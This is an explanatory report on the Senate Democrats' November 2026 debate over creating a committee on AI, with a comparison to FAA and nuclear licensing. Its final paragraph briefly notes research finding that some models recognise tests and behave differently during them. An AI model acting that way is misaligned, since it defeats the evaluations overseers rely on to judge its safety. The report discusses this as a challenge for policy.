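# The Senate Democrats' Debate over a Select Committee on AI, November 2026

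## The election, the new Congress and how Senate committees work

Democrats won control of the United States Senate in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Within three weeks they were debating how the chamber should deal with artificial intelligence once the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027. The debate covers both the rules themselves, such as outside testing of AI models, and which committees should handle the subject. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants the Senate to consider a select committee, a committee created for a particular subject. Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was then running for party leader, preferred a joint committee with the House of Representatives. Other senators would rather leave AI to existing committees. They share the aim of putting guardrails around AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as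 Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

Committee design determines who writes the bills, and it can determine who has the power to force an AI company to hand over documents.

### The Senate result

It was clear on election night that Democrats had won the Senate, and PBS News published *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) before midnight. The exact size of the majority was not known for two more weeks. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, according to Altimari and Lesniewski's *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (2026). This was the party's largest midterm gain since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*.

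The wins by Adam Hamilton in Kansas, Scott Colom in Mississippi and James Talarico in Texas were surprising, since Democrats had not won a Senate race in any of those states for decades. Their arrival makes the majority larger but harder to lead. Many of the incoming senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, and they may not vote for an AI bill that a senator from Vermont or Massachusetts would like.

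The final count is 56 seats for the Democratic caucus (the senators who organize together) and 44 for Republicans. The caucus includes 54 Democrats and two independents, one of whom is Bernie Sanders of Vermont. On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter about the party's plans that said only that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats". The dates suggest that the wording was cautious because of Alaska, where the Associated Press had called the race for the Democrat, Mary Peltola, two days earlier but the state had not yet certified the result.

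Alaska certified the result on November 23. Gooding (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that Peltola received 144,486 votes and the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, received 131,965. Peltola won by a little over four percentage points, and Alaska pays for a recount only when the margin is below half a point. Sullivan conceded, as Hutzler (2026) reported on November 24 in *GOP's Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola's win*. Hickenlooper's upper figure was therefore correct.

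Democrats have not had a Senate majority this big since the end of the 111th Congress in January 2011, when they held 58 seats. They also won back the House, gaining 42 seats by KSL's count as of November 17. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become speaker. President Donald Trump, a Republican, remains in office throughout the 120th Congress, which runs until January 3, 2029.

It is harder to say how much AI contributed to these results. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That answer combines two subjects, so a voter who picked it may have been thinking about an electricity bill rather than superintelligence.

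### Three kinds of committee

A standing committee is a permanent committee of one chamber. The Senate has 16 of them, and its rules give each one a fixed subject area. The Judiciary Committee, for example, handles the courts and antitrust law, and the Armed Services Committee handles the military. A standing committee has legislative jurisdiction over its area, which is the right to receive bills, amend them and report them (send them on) to the full Senate. It can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. No standing committee has AI as its subject area, and bills on liability for AI products and on exports of AI chips would probably go to different committees.

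The Senate can create a select committee by passing a resolution, without the approval of the House or the president. The resolution sets how many members the committee has, how much money it may spend, how long it lasts, and whether it can issue subpoenas and receive bills. Select committees can therefore have very different powers. The Select Committee on Intelligence writes legislation, but the Special Committee on Aging ("special" means much the same as "select" here) can only hold hearings and investigate, and cannot report a bill. A senator who calls for "a select committee on AI" could mean either kind.

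Joint committees have members from both the House and the Senate. Both chambers must agree to create one, so a Senate leader would need the House's agreement even with strong support in the Senate. There are four permanent joint committees, covering the economy, taxation, the Library of Congress and government printing. They study, advise and supervise, while the ordinary committees of each chamber send bills to the floor.

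### How a bill moves, and where it stops

Any senator can introduce a bill. The presiding officer, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends it to the committee whose jurisdiction covers its main subject. Most bills go no further, usually because the committee's chair never schedules them for action. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee normally holds hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on the text. A majority of the committee can then report the bill to the full Senate, where it waits on a calendar for floor time. A bill can bypass committee, but a large, technical bill that does so misses the stage at which senators normally work out the details.

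Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so opponents can filibuster the bill on the floor, blocking a vote by refusing to let debate end. The majority can end debate with a cloture vote, which requires 60 of the 100 senators for legislation. Opponents can often force two cloture votes, one on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. After that, the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. Democrats hold 56 seats, so they are four votes short of cloture even if all of them vote for it.

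The House has to pass the same text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. A veto sends the bill back to Congress, which can override the veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of any AI bill still pending on January 3 will have to reintroduce it and start over.

### What the majority leader controls

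Most of the Senate majority leader's power comes from custom rather than the written rules. The most important custom is that the presiding officer calls on the leader first when several senators want to speak. This lets the leader decide which bills the Senate takes up, when it takes them up, and when to attempt cloture. It also lets the leader offer amendments first and fill the available slots, which shuts out other senators' amendments. Leaders also have a large say in committee assignments. Creating a select committee requires a resolution, so its supporters would want the leader to find floor time for that resolution.

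A majority leader can't order a committee chair to hold a markup and can't guarantee 60 votes, but a bill without the leader's help usually waits. In September 2026, when Republicans controlled the Senate, Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their bipartisan AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

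A leader can also decide how the Senate learns about a subject. Chuck Schumer of New York, who has led Senate Democrats since 2017, was majority leader when interest in AI surged in 2023. He organized off-the-record meetings on it for senators, and the Senate's AI work largely followed that format. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work on AI policy at the advocacy group CAIDP, objected at the time. In an opinion piece, they still call the choice a "consequential mistake" because much of the Senate's work on AI then took place out of public view.

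### Schumer against Van Hollen

Senate Democrats choose their leader by secret ballot before the new Congress meets. The 2026 race was the first contested one for Democratic leader in more than three decades, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

Van Hollen entered the leadership race on November 12, nine days after the election. He and Schumer agree on most issues, so he ran on the need for a new face, arguing that the party's huge wins were a call for change. Schumer's side saw the wins as an endorsement of his strategy and choice of candidates, and pointed to his experience dealing with Trump and Jeffries. According to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), Van Hollen campaigned in public, backed by progressive groups and thousands of calls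 to senators' offices, while Schumer talked to senators privately, one at a time.

Schumer was the favorite. Before the vote, MPR News counted more than 15 public commitments for him and six for Van Hollen: Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and three newcomers, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota and Troy Jackson of Maine. Elliott (2026), in *Senate Democrats Meet to Pick Between Schumer and Van Hollen*, counted seven supporters for Van Hollen, who put the number at about 15 himself. Elliott wrote that 28 votes were needed to win, which looks one too low, since a majority of 56 is 29.

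The caucus met on December 1, and Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12. Van Hollen received about twice as many votes as he had public supporters, but a few fewer than he had hoped for. Lee (2026) explains in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that incoming senators could vote and departing ones did not take part. Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts said afterwards that they had backed Van Hollen. The tally left out six of the caucus's 56 members, and ABC News could not establish whether they were absent or abstained. Schumer would have won even if all six had voted against him.

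Two days later Schumer named his leadership team (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). Brian Schatz of Hawaii becomes majority whip, the leader's deputy and chief vote-counter. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts will chair the party's steering committee, and Sanders remains chair of outreach despite having voted against Schumer. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) interprets the leadership vote as a preference for the more moderate candidate over one who wanted sweeping changes, including to the filibuster. This matters for AI legislation because the 60-vote threshold looks more likely to survive under Schumer than it would have under Van Hollen.

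### Why the race gave Hickenlooper an opening

For about three weeks in November, two senators competed for their colleagues' votes for leader, and the winner would control the Senate's schedule. This gave other senators a good opportunity to make requests. Some withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated over committee seats or leadership posts, according to MPR News. Hickenlooper, who had just won reelection, asked about policy. In a November 19 letter to both candidates, he tied the choice of leader to AI and raised the select committee as something to consider.

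The secret ballot limits this kind of bargaining because nobody can check whether a senator who promised a vote delivered it. A public letter partly avoids this problem by inviting a public answer, which remains on record after the vote. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that Van Hollen had replied by November 23 with a plan that included a joint committee. Because the candidates differed so little on most issues, a detailed position on AI was also one of the few ways for a challenger to stand out.

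The November proposal for a select committee on AI seems to have mattered more because of its timing than because the idea was new. Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan one on September 29, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). But Republicans controlled the floor then, and there was no leadership race in which to press the idea.

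Hickenlooper's leverage was limited, though. Schumer won by 26 votes and did not need any single senator, and the candidate who answered with a joint committee lost. Schumer does not appear to have announced any decision on an AI committee between December 1 and December 6. Republicans hold the Senate majority until January 3, so Democrats cannot create a committee by themselves before then. Schumer has also said that he will not run again in 2028, according to PBS News' *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028* (2026). His Senate term ends with the 120th Congress, so he has two years to act on AI as leader.

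### Timeline, September to December 2026

- **September 15:** Hawley and Blumenthal press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.
- **September 29:** Luján calls for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI.
- **November 3:** Democrats win control of the Senate.
- **November 12:** Van Hollen enters the race for Democratic leader.
- **November 16:** Fortune publishes Hickenlooper's views on regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, in Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.
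- **November 17:** The Associated Press calls Alaska for Peltola, the 56th seat.
- **November 19:** Hickenlooper writes to Schumer and Van Hollen.
- **November 23:** Alaska certifies Peltola's win. News coverage of Van Hollen's AI plan appears the same day.
- **December 1:** Senate Democrats elect Schumer, 38 to 12.
- **December 3:** Schumer announces the leadership team for the 120th Congress.
- **December 6:** News breaks that Schumer will not seek reelection in 2028.

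## The case for a Senate select committee on AI

Hickenlooper discussed the select committee in only three sentences of his November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In the rest, he explains why the Senate needs to hurry, what Democrats should offer voters and what the next majority leader should do first. Luján and Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already asked for such a committee in September, and Gallego described it in much more detail than Hickenlooper did.

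### Hickenlooper's letter

Hickenlooper begins by writing that AI threatens to upend every part of American life and that the Senate is "acting too slowly". He gives no examples, but one comes from late September. As the Senate entered its last week before the midterms, the only AI measure with a real chance of passing before then dealt with electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

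Hickenlooper also has his own example, a bill that never became law. He, Luján and four other members of the Senate Commerce Committee introduced it in 2023 to make higher-risk uses of AI more transparent and accountable, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). Three of the six sponsors were Republicans, including John Thune of South Dakota, who has since become majority leader.

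Van Hollen agreed that the Senate was too slow. At a news conference on the day of the letter, he said that it "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). But he blamed the chamber's procedures, which he wanted to overhaul, for letting bills languish when powerful companies oppose them. If he is right about the cause, a select committee would fix only part of the problem. It could help senators understand AI sooner and draft better bills, but it couldn't give those bills floor time or end a filibuster.

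Hickenlooper then argues in the letter that Democrats have a "two-year audition" before the 2028 presidential election and should use it to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He doesn't define these priorities, but the worries he lists give some idea of what he means. He writes that young people fear AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, families fear higher energy bills, farmers fear that data centers will drain their water, and AI experts are warning of a catastrophic incident in the short term. He also lists war, blackouts, terrorism and extreme inequality, but expects AI to bring breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture.

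He wants the next majority leader to have a "day-one plan" for regulation. He wants it to include support for third-party evaluation, meaning tests of AI models by people independent of the developer, as well as protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He is less firm about competition and open-source AI, where he only wants the Senate to "examine" what would help, and about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement), which he would "consider" banning.

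The plan does not deal directly with energy bills, water or entry-level jobs, so it has no policy on affordability, even though that is one of the priorities. This seems a real weakness in a letter about what Democrats can show voters in two years, since voters see their electricity bills every month.

Hickenlooper raises the committee last. "Meeting this moment requires more than just legislation," he writes, and Democrats should "consider" a select committee with the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI. He says it could complement the work of other committees and keep a "constant spotlight" on the subject. The Associated Press called this a proposal in its headline, which is a little stronger than what he wrote.

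Hickenlooper's publicity suggests that the rules matter more to him than the committee. His press release about the letter, carried by Targeted News Service, has a headline about his safety, affordability and accountability agenda. On November 24 and December 3 he released videos calling on Congress to pass guardrails, and neither headline mentions a committee. He may also have worded the request mildly because he was writing to both candidates and had not picked one. *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question* (Frank and Scribner, 2026) reports that two days before the letter, neither he nor Colorado's other senator, Michael Bennet, would commit to supporting Schumer.

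### What the letter leaves open

Hickenlooper doesn't specify the committee's size, jurisdiction, party balance or end date, and he doesn't mention subpoenas. A resolution to create the committee would have to settle most of these details.

If the committee is to "complement" existing ones, as he says, they would presumably keep their right to handle bills. His "constant" spotlight suggests a body that lasts for at least a full Congress, rather than one that closes after investigating a single event. "Power" could well mean subpoenas, but it could also mean little more than a budget and a hearing room.

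The vagueness has an advantage, since every detail would give some committee chair a reason to object. But it also makes support hard to interpret, because a senator who wants a small investigative panel and one who wants a large permanent committee that writes bills could both say they agree with Hickenlooper.

### Gallego and Luján asked first

Gallego wrote to Thune and Schumer in September to ask for a committee that would start work when the next Congress opens. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wanted both parties to share its membership and leadership, and he wanted it to have subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations".

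Gallego's office tied the request to two events at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, had quit and warned that the whole industry was rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves and could then destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, responded to Coxon's departure by putting the chance that AI destroys humanity in the next decade at more than ten percent. According to the office, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan to tackle the problem.

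Hubinger's number is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases, but Gallego's argument doesn't depend on it. He wrote that Congress need not settle every expert disagreement about "timelines or probabilities" before acting. He also acknowledged AI's potential benefits, citing an estimate that it could raise global GDP by as much as 7 percent, or nearly $7 trillion, over ten years.

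The two senators' descriptions of the committee compare as follows.

| | Gallego, September 2026 | Hickenlooper, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Thune and Schumer | Schumer and Van Hollen |
| Start | Opening of the next Congress | No date |
| Party balance | Bipartisan members and leaders | Not specified |
| Subpoenas | Yes | Not specified |
| Role in legislation | Recommends it | Complements other committees |
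| Size and end date | None in the press release | Not specified |

Gallego's committee would recommend legislation, which is weaker than reporting it. A standing committee would still have to take up each recommendation, turn it into a bill and schedule a markup.

Luján also wrote to Thune and Schumer to ask for a bipartisan select committee. His press release, which Targeted News Service reprinted, is dated September 28, and Keith covered the request the next day. Much like Hickenlooper, Luján argued that AI is moving faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures, so Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep up and coordinate policy.

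Luján, who wants a select committee, is already the top Democrat on the Commerce subcommittee for telecommunications and media, which covers some of this subject (Office of Senator Luján, *Ranking Member Luján Leads Telecommunications and Media Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). He could have argued that his own panel should do more. His support for a new body is some evidence that people inside the existing committees see a gap, although he may also hope for a seat on the new one.

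### Why advocates want a dedicated committee

Gallego's list of tasks for the committee shows how many areas AI affects. He wanted it to hold hearings on national security, respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy, and assess the risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure. He also wanted it to examine AI's demand for energy and study how the United States could set safeguards and still lead in developing the technology.

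The Senate currently divides those tasks among at least seven standing committees. Armed Services covers defense; Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions covers workers; Commerce covers consumer protection; Judiciary covers civil rights; and Rules and Administration covers federal elections. Homeland Security and Energy share most of the rest. An eighth committee, Banking, handles export controls and called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to testify on December 3. The division is confusing enough that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, produces a cheat sheet on it for congressional staff, *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

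Advocates would say that AI doesn't divide up this way. The same frontier model can help a hacker, give a teenager bad advice and do the work of a junior programmer. Its developer makes one decision about whether to release it, and no Senate committee focuses mainly on that decision. Commerce comes closest, but committees tend to look at AI through the subjects they already cover. When Luján's subcommittee held a hearing on AI, he used it to examine AI's role in building broadband networks, including under a federal grant program. That was reasonable for a telecommunications panel, but it had very little to do with what worried Coxon.

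Suppose senators wanted to know whether Anthropic really lacks a plan for the risk that Hubinger described. They would need internal documents and staff who can tell a serious safety plan from a thin one. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will hold subpoena power in both chambers from January 3, so the existing committees will be able to get the documents. A select committee would mainly add the expert staff. It could use its own budget to hire technical people who work only on AI, and senators from other committees could consult them.

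A select committee could give AI constant attention because it would have no other subject. Standing committees have many other duties. On Commerce, for example, AI hearings compete for time with hearings on airlines, fisheries and highway safety.

The Senate has already tried a lighter way to coordinate its work on AI. In May 2024 the bipartisan working group that had hosted Schumer's closed-door meetings on AI published a roadmap for the committees. The group told them to prioritize protecting children online, developing a testing framework for self-driving vehicles and considering bans on AI uses such as social scoring, in which a government or company rates people by their behavior. According to The Washington Times (2024), the roadmap proposed no specific legislation.

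This history helps the advocates, because the working group had no power to make a committee act on its advice. But Gallego's plan has a similar weakness, since his committee would send its recommendations to the same chairs. Public hearings and subpoenas would make those recommendations better informed and harder to ignore than a roadmap, though the chairs would still not have to act on them.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants a dedicated committee, though one that includes the House. Its main reason, given in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, is that it considers the automation of AI research an urgent threat.

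The case for a select committee is strong on jurisdiction and expertise but weaker on speed, the point Hickenlooper starts with. A new committee would begin without staff and would probably spend months of a 24-month Congress hiring them. Other committee chairs, some of whom object to giving up jurisdiction, could also use the new committee as a reason to wait.

### Bipartisan committee or Democratic showcase?

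Gallego wanted Republicans to help lead the committee, but Hickenlooper wrote that its spotlight would have the effect of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That statement could give Republicans, as the minority, a reason not to join.

Some of the difference comes from the audience. Gallego and Luján were writing while Republicans held the majority, so they needed Thune's support. They had some reason to hope for it. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune said on September 14 that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress. Hickenlooper was writing to two Democrats in the middle of a party contest, and he asked for an open discussion "within our caucus".

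Hickenlooper's record is also more bipartisan than his letter. In February 2026, he and fellow Democrat Maria Cantwell reintroduced an AI bill with two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The bill would authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, to develop standards and work with companies and universities (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). The November letter doesn't rule out Republican members, and Senate committees normally include both parties. Any real disagreement concerns who leads the committee and what they use it for.

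The two aims would conflict first over subpoenas. On November 23 Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a statement that Hendrix and Jackson collected. Many Democrats would like an AI committee to join that investigation. If the committee's Republican co-leader had to approve each subpoena, it would probably never subpoena a member of Trump's cabinet. If the Democratic chair could act alone, the committee would issue the subpoena, but this would give Republicans a reason to treat its later work on model testing as part of the 2028 campaign.

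The vote count favors Gallego's design. Senators can filibuster a resolution as well as a bill, so a determined Republican minority could stop Democrats from creating the committee. Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome that filibuster, and at least four to pass any law that came out of the committee's work. Sharing leadership is a fairly small concession to make when asking for those votes. It may also suit the new Democratic senators from Republican-leaning states.

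One committee could probably serve both purposes if Democrats build it the way Gallego suggested and accept a smaller political reward. They could take credit for creating it and for any law that followed, but Republicans would share that credit and could slow the work. Designing the committee around Hickenlooper's political aim would be riskier, because Republicans would have little reason to approve a committee meant to make Democrats look good. Democrats who want to investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies won't need a select committee, since they will chair the standing committees from January.

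## Hickenlooper's comparison with nuclear weapons and airplanes

Three days before he sent his letter, Hickenlooper spoke remotely to a Fortune business forum in Detroit about what he wants from AI rules. According to the headline on Gioino's report of the interview, he wants to "regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes", but he did not go that far himself.

Hickenlooper said the country already has rules for other powerful technologies. "We regulate nuclear weapons," he told the interviewer, Diane Brady. "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service." He then said that "we need to look at" which fundamental safeguards AI should have. He did not publish a licensing scheme, name an agency to run one or say that a company should need permission to release a model.

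The comparison is still worth testing because many people make it, and some of them do want approval before release. Fortune (2023) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked a festival audience whether they would board a plane that no one had tested. He added that even sandwiches are regulated much more heavily than AI systems.

### Self-improvement, the American lead and China

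Hickenlooper's clearest worry in the interview was recursive self-improvement. "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," he said, and he described machines "reinventing themselves" outside the domain they are supposed to stay in. Gioino connects this to a September paper in which more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion."

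The word "unlimited" leaves room for some self-improvement, and the letter that followed was just as careful about a ban. But a law would have to define the limit. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a company used a coding agent to improve its training software, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica is skeptical of new AI regulation in general, but this problem exists regardless. Companies already use AI for ordinary programming, so a loose definition would outlaw work that few people object to.

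Hickenlooper also wants American companies to win. He said it was good that they are pushing as fast as they can, and that American frontier AI should be the best in the world because it could "dominate the globe". When Brady asked about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned, Hickenlooper said he wasn't comfortable sharing American technology with China "at any level".

These aims can conflict. If self-improving AI is the fastest route to better models, limiting it could reduce the United States' lead. His position on China would ease the conflict a little, since a country that is further ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because China can also make progress with its own technology.

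### The permitting bill

The only bill Hickenlooper backed in the interview was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, and makes large data centers pay for the grid upgrades built to serve them. He said the cost of new power lines and substations would be "completely borne by the data center", and called the bill a compromise he wished went further.

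The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, the same day as his letter, and 15 Democrats, including Schumer, voted for it (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Hickenlooper voted yes and Bennet voted no (Shaw, 2026, *CO senators split on energy permitting bill amid pushback*). The House approved it by 249 to 176 on December 1, with most Democrats against (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

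The timing may explain why his letter has no policy on energy bills. He could reasonably have thought that the Senate was dealing with them that day.

How much the law will help households is less clear. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman et al., 2026) estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under it, about $35 billion more than under the old policy. Utilities would use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay for transmission. Edwards gives the period as ten years, so the extra money comes to about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a year per household even if households received all of it. Cha and Kircher (2026), two academics who wrote to congressional staff before the vote, expected "little or no affordability benefit" and a faster buildout of data centers that voters don't want. "Completely borne" also depends on federal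 regulators, who still have to put the charges into effect.

Hickenlooper cited airplanes as a case in which companies need approval first, but he also voted to make federal approvals faster. He probably objects only to slow approval.

### How the FAA approves an airplane

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner in stages. The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The agency and the company agree on which safety rules apply. For a large passenger jet, most of these are in a set of federal standards called Part 25. If the airplane has a new feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company must then use calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets every rule. FAA engineers review the evidence, and the agency's own pilots fly the airplane. The FAA says the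 process takes five to nine years for a completely new type.

Part 25 is demanding and specific. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable". Engineers usually take this to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

After approving the design, the FAA examines the factory. A production certificate means that the manufacturer's quality system can produce airplanes that match the approved design. Each finished airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

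After an airplane enters service, manufacturers and airlines must report serious faults to the FAA, which can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. A major design change needs a new approval.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all of this itself, so federal law allows it to delegate. Large manufacturers such as Boeing have units of employees who check test results, decide whether parts of the design meet the rules and sometimes issue certificates. The company pays them, but in this work they are supposed to represent the FAA.

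In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding to the Part 25 standards some approvals that it often grants (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). In October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification and cited foreign competition (Ryan (2026), in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Opponents of AI licensing make the same argument about China, so copying the aviation model would not end the dispute over speed.

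### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegated checking can fail. The MAX was an updated version of an airplane the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically in certain conditions.

During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The software acted on a reading from a single sensor. This design would have broken the rule against single failures if Boeing had classed a malfunction as catastrophic. The company gave it a lower rating, partly because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

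In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the airplane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

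Delegation was only partly to blame, since the FAA would have relied on Boeing for information even if its own staff had done every check. But delegation made things worse, because the people best placed to warn the agency worked for the company that would pay for the delay.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 but did not end delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it, and check key assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain safety findings. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume the work on alternate weeks. Even after 346 deaths, the agency evidently saw no practical way to do without the manufacturer's staff.

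An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them thoroughly, and many of those people work for the developers.

### Weapons and reactors

Hickenlooper's other example, nuclear weapons, is harder to apply because the government owns them rather than regulating them as it does airplanes. Contractors run the laboratories and factories that design and build the weapons, but federal law makes it a crime for a private person or company to possess one, and there is no license to apply for.

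By contrast, companies own most American civilian nuclear reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them. The NRC also licenses radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals, or lets states do so. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, when it still oversaw the whole nuclear field through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a construction permit and later an operating license, or for one license that combines the two. It submits a detailed safety analysis, which the NRC's staff check against written standards. The staff also study the reactor's environmental effects, and an independent committee of experts reviews the safety case before the commission decides. This process took nearly four years for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from March 2008 to February 2012. NRC inspectors work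 full time at each operating plant.

If "we regulate nuclear weapons" were taken literally as a model for AI, the government would own the most capable systems and companies would be banned from having them. That doesn't fit the rest of the interview, in which Hickenlooper praised private companies for moving fast. Reactor licensing fits much better. The weapons model may still apply to one part of his thinking, a ban on unlimited self-improvement, because the ban would treat it as too dangerous for any company to do, even with a license.

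*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the civilian side of the comparison much further than Hickenlooper did. It would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and require safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much like the NRC's inspectors. Hickenlooper's remark could support this design, but it could also support far less regulation.

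### A new model goes through airplane-style approval

Suppose Congress has copied the FAA's process and given a federal AI office the power to approve models. (The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be an obvious candidate, but it does not have that power today.) A company finishes training a frontier model in March and wants to start selling it in May, both as a chatbot and as an agent that can work inside other companies' computer systems. The approval process might have the following stages.

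| Stage | Standard | Tester | Approver | Trigger for retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Limits on dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen | Company staff and an outside laboratory | Federal AI office | Further training, or the discovery of a new ability |
| Production | The system that customers use matches the one tested, and is secure against theft | Outside auditor | Federal AI office | A change to safety filters, security or the release process |
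| Each product | Limits for that use, such as what an agent may do inside a bank's computers | Company staff | Company staff acting for the office | New tools or a riskier type of customer |
| Service | Prompt reporting and repair of serious faults | Company monitors and outside researchers | Federal AI office, which can suspend the model | A serious incident |

The rule that companies must report faults would be useful for AI, and so would the power to suspend a model. The third stage needs more adaptation. Two airplanes from the same factory can differ because a worker left out a bolt, but copies of a model are identical, so checking each copy would be pointless. Their uses differ, though, and a chatbot that helps with homework poses different risks from an agent that can move money, even when both run on the same model.

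Suspension also works only while the company controls the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and the AI office cannot recall those copies. Almost every problem with such a model would have to be found at the design stage.

The example has a more serious problem at the design stage, because the standard in the first row doesn't exist yet. Aviation engineers can calculate how often a valve will fail, but nobody can give a comparable figure for how often a model will help someone make a weapon, and there is no agreement on how much help is too much. The November framework also says that AI has "no common measuring stick". Researchers have found that some models, unlike aircraft parts, can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

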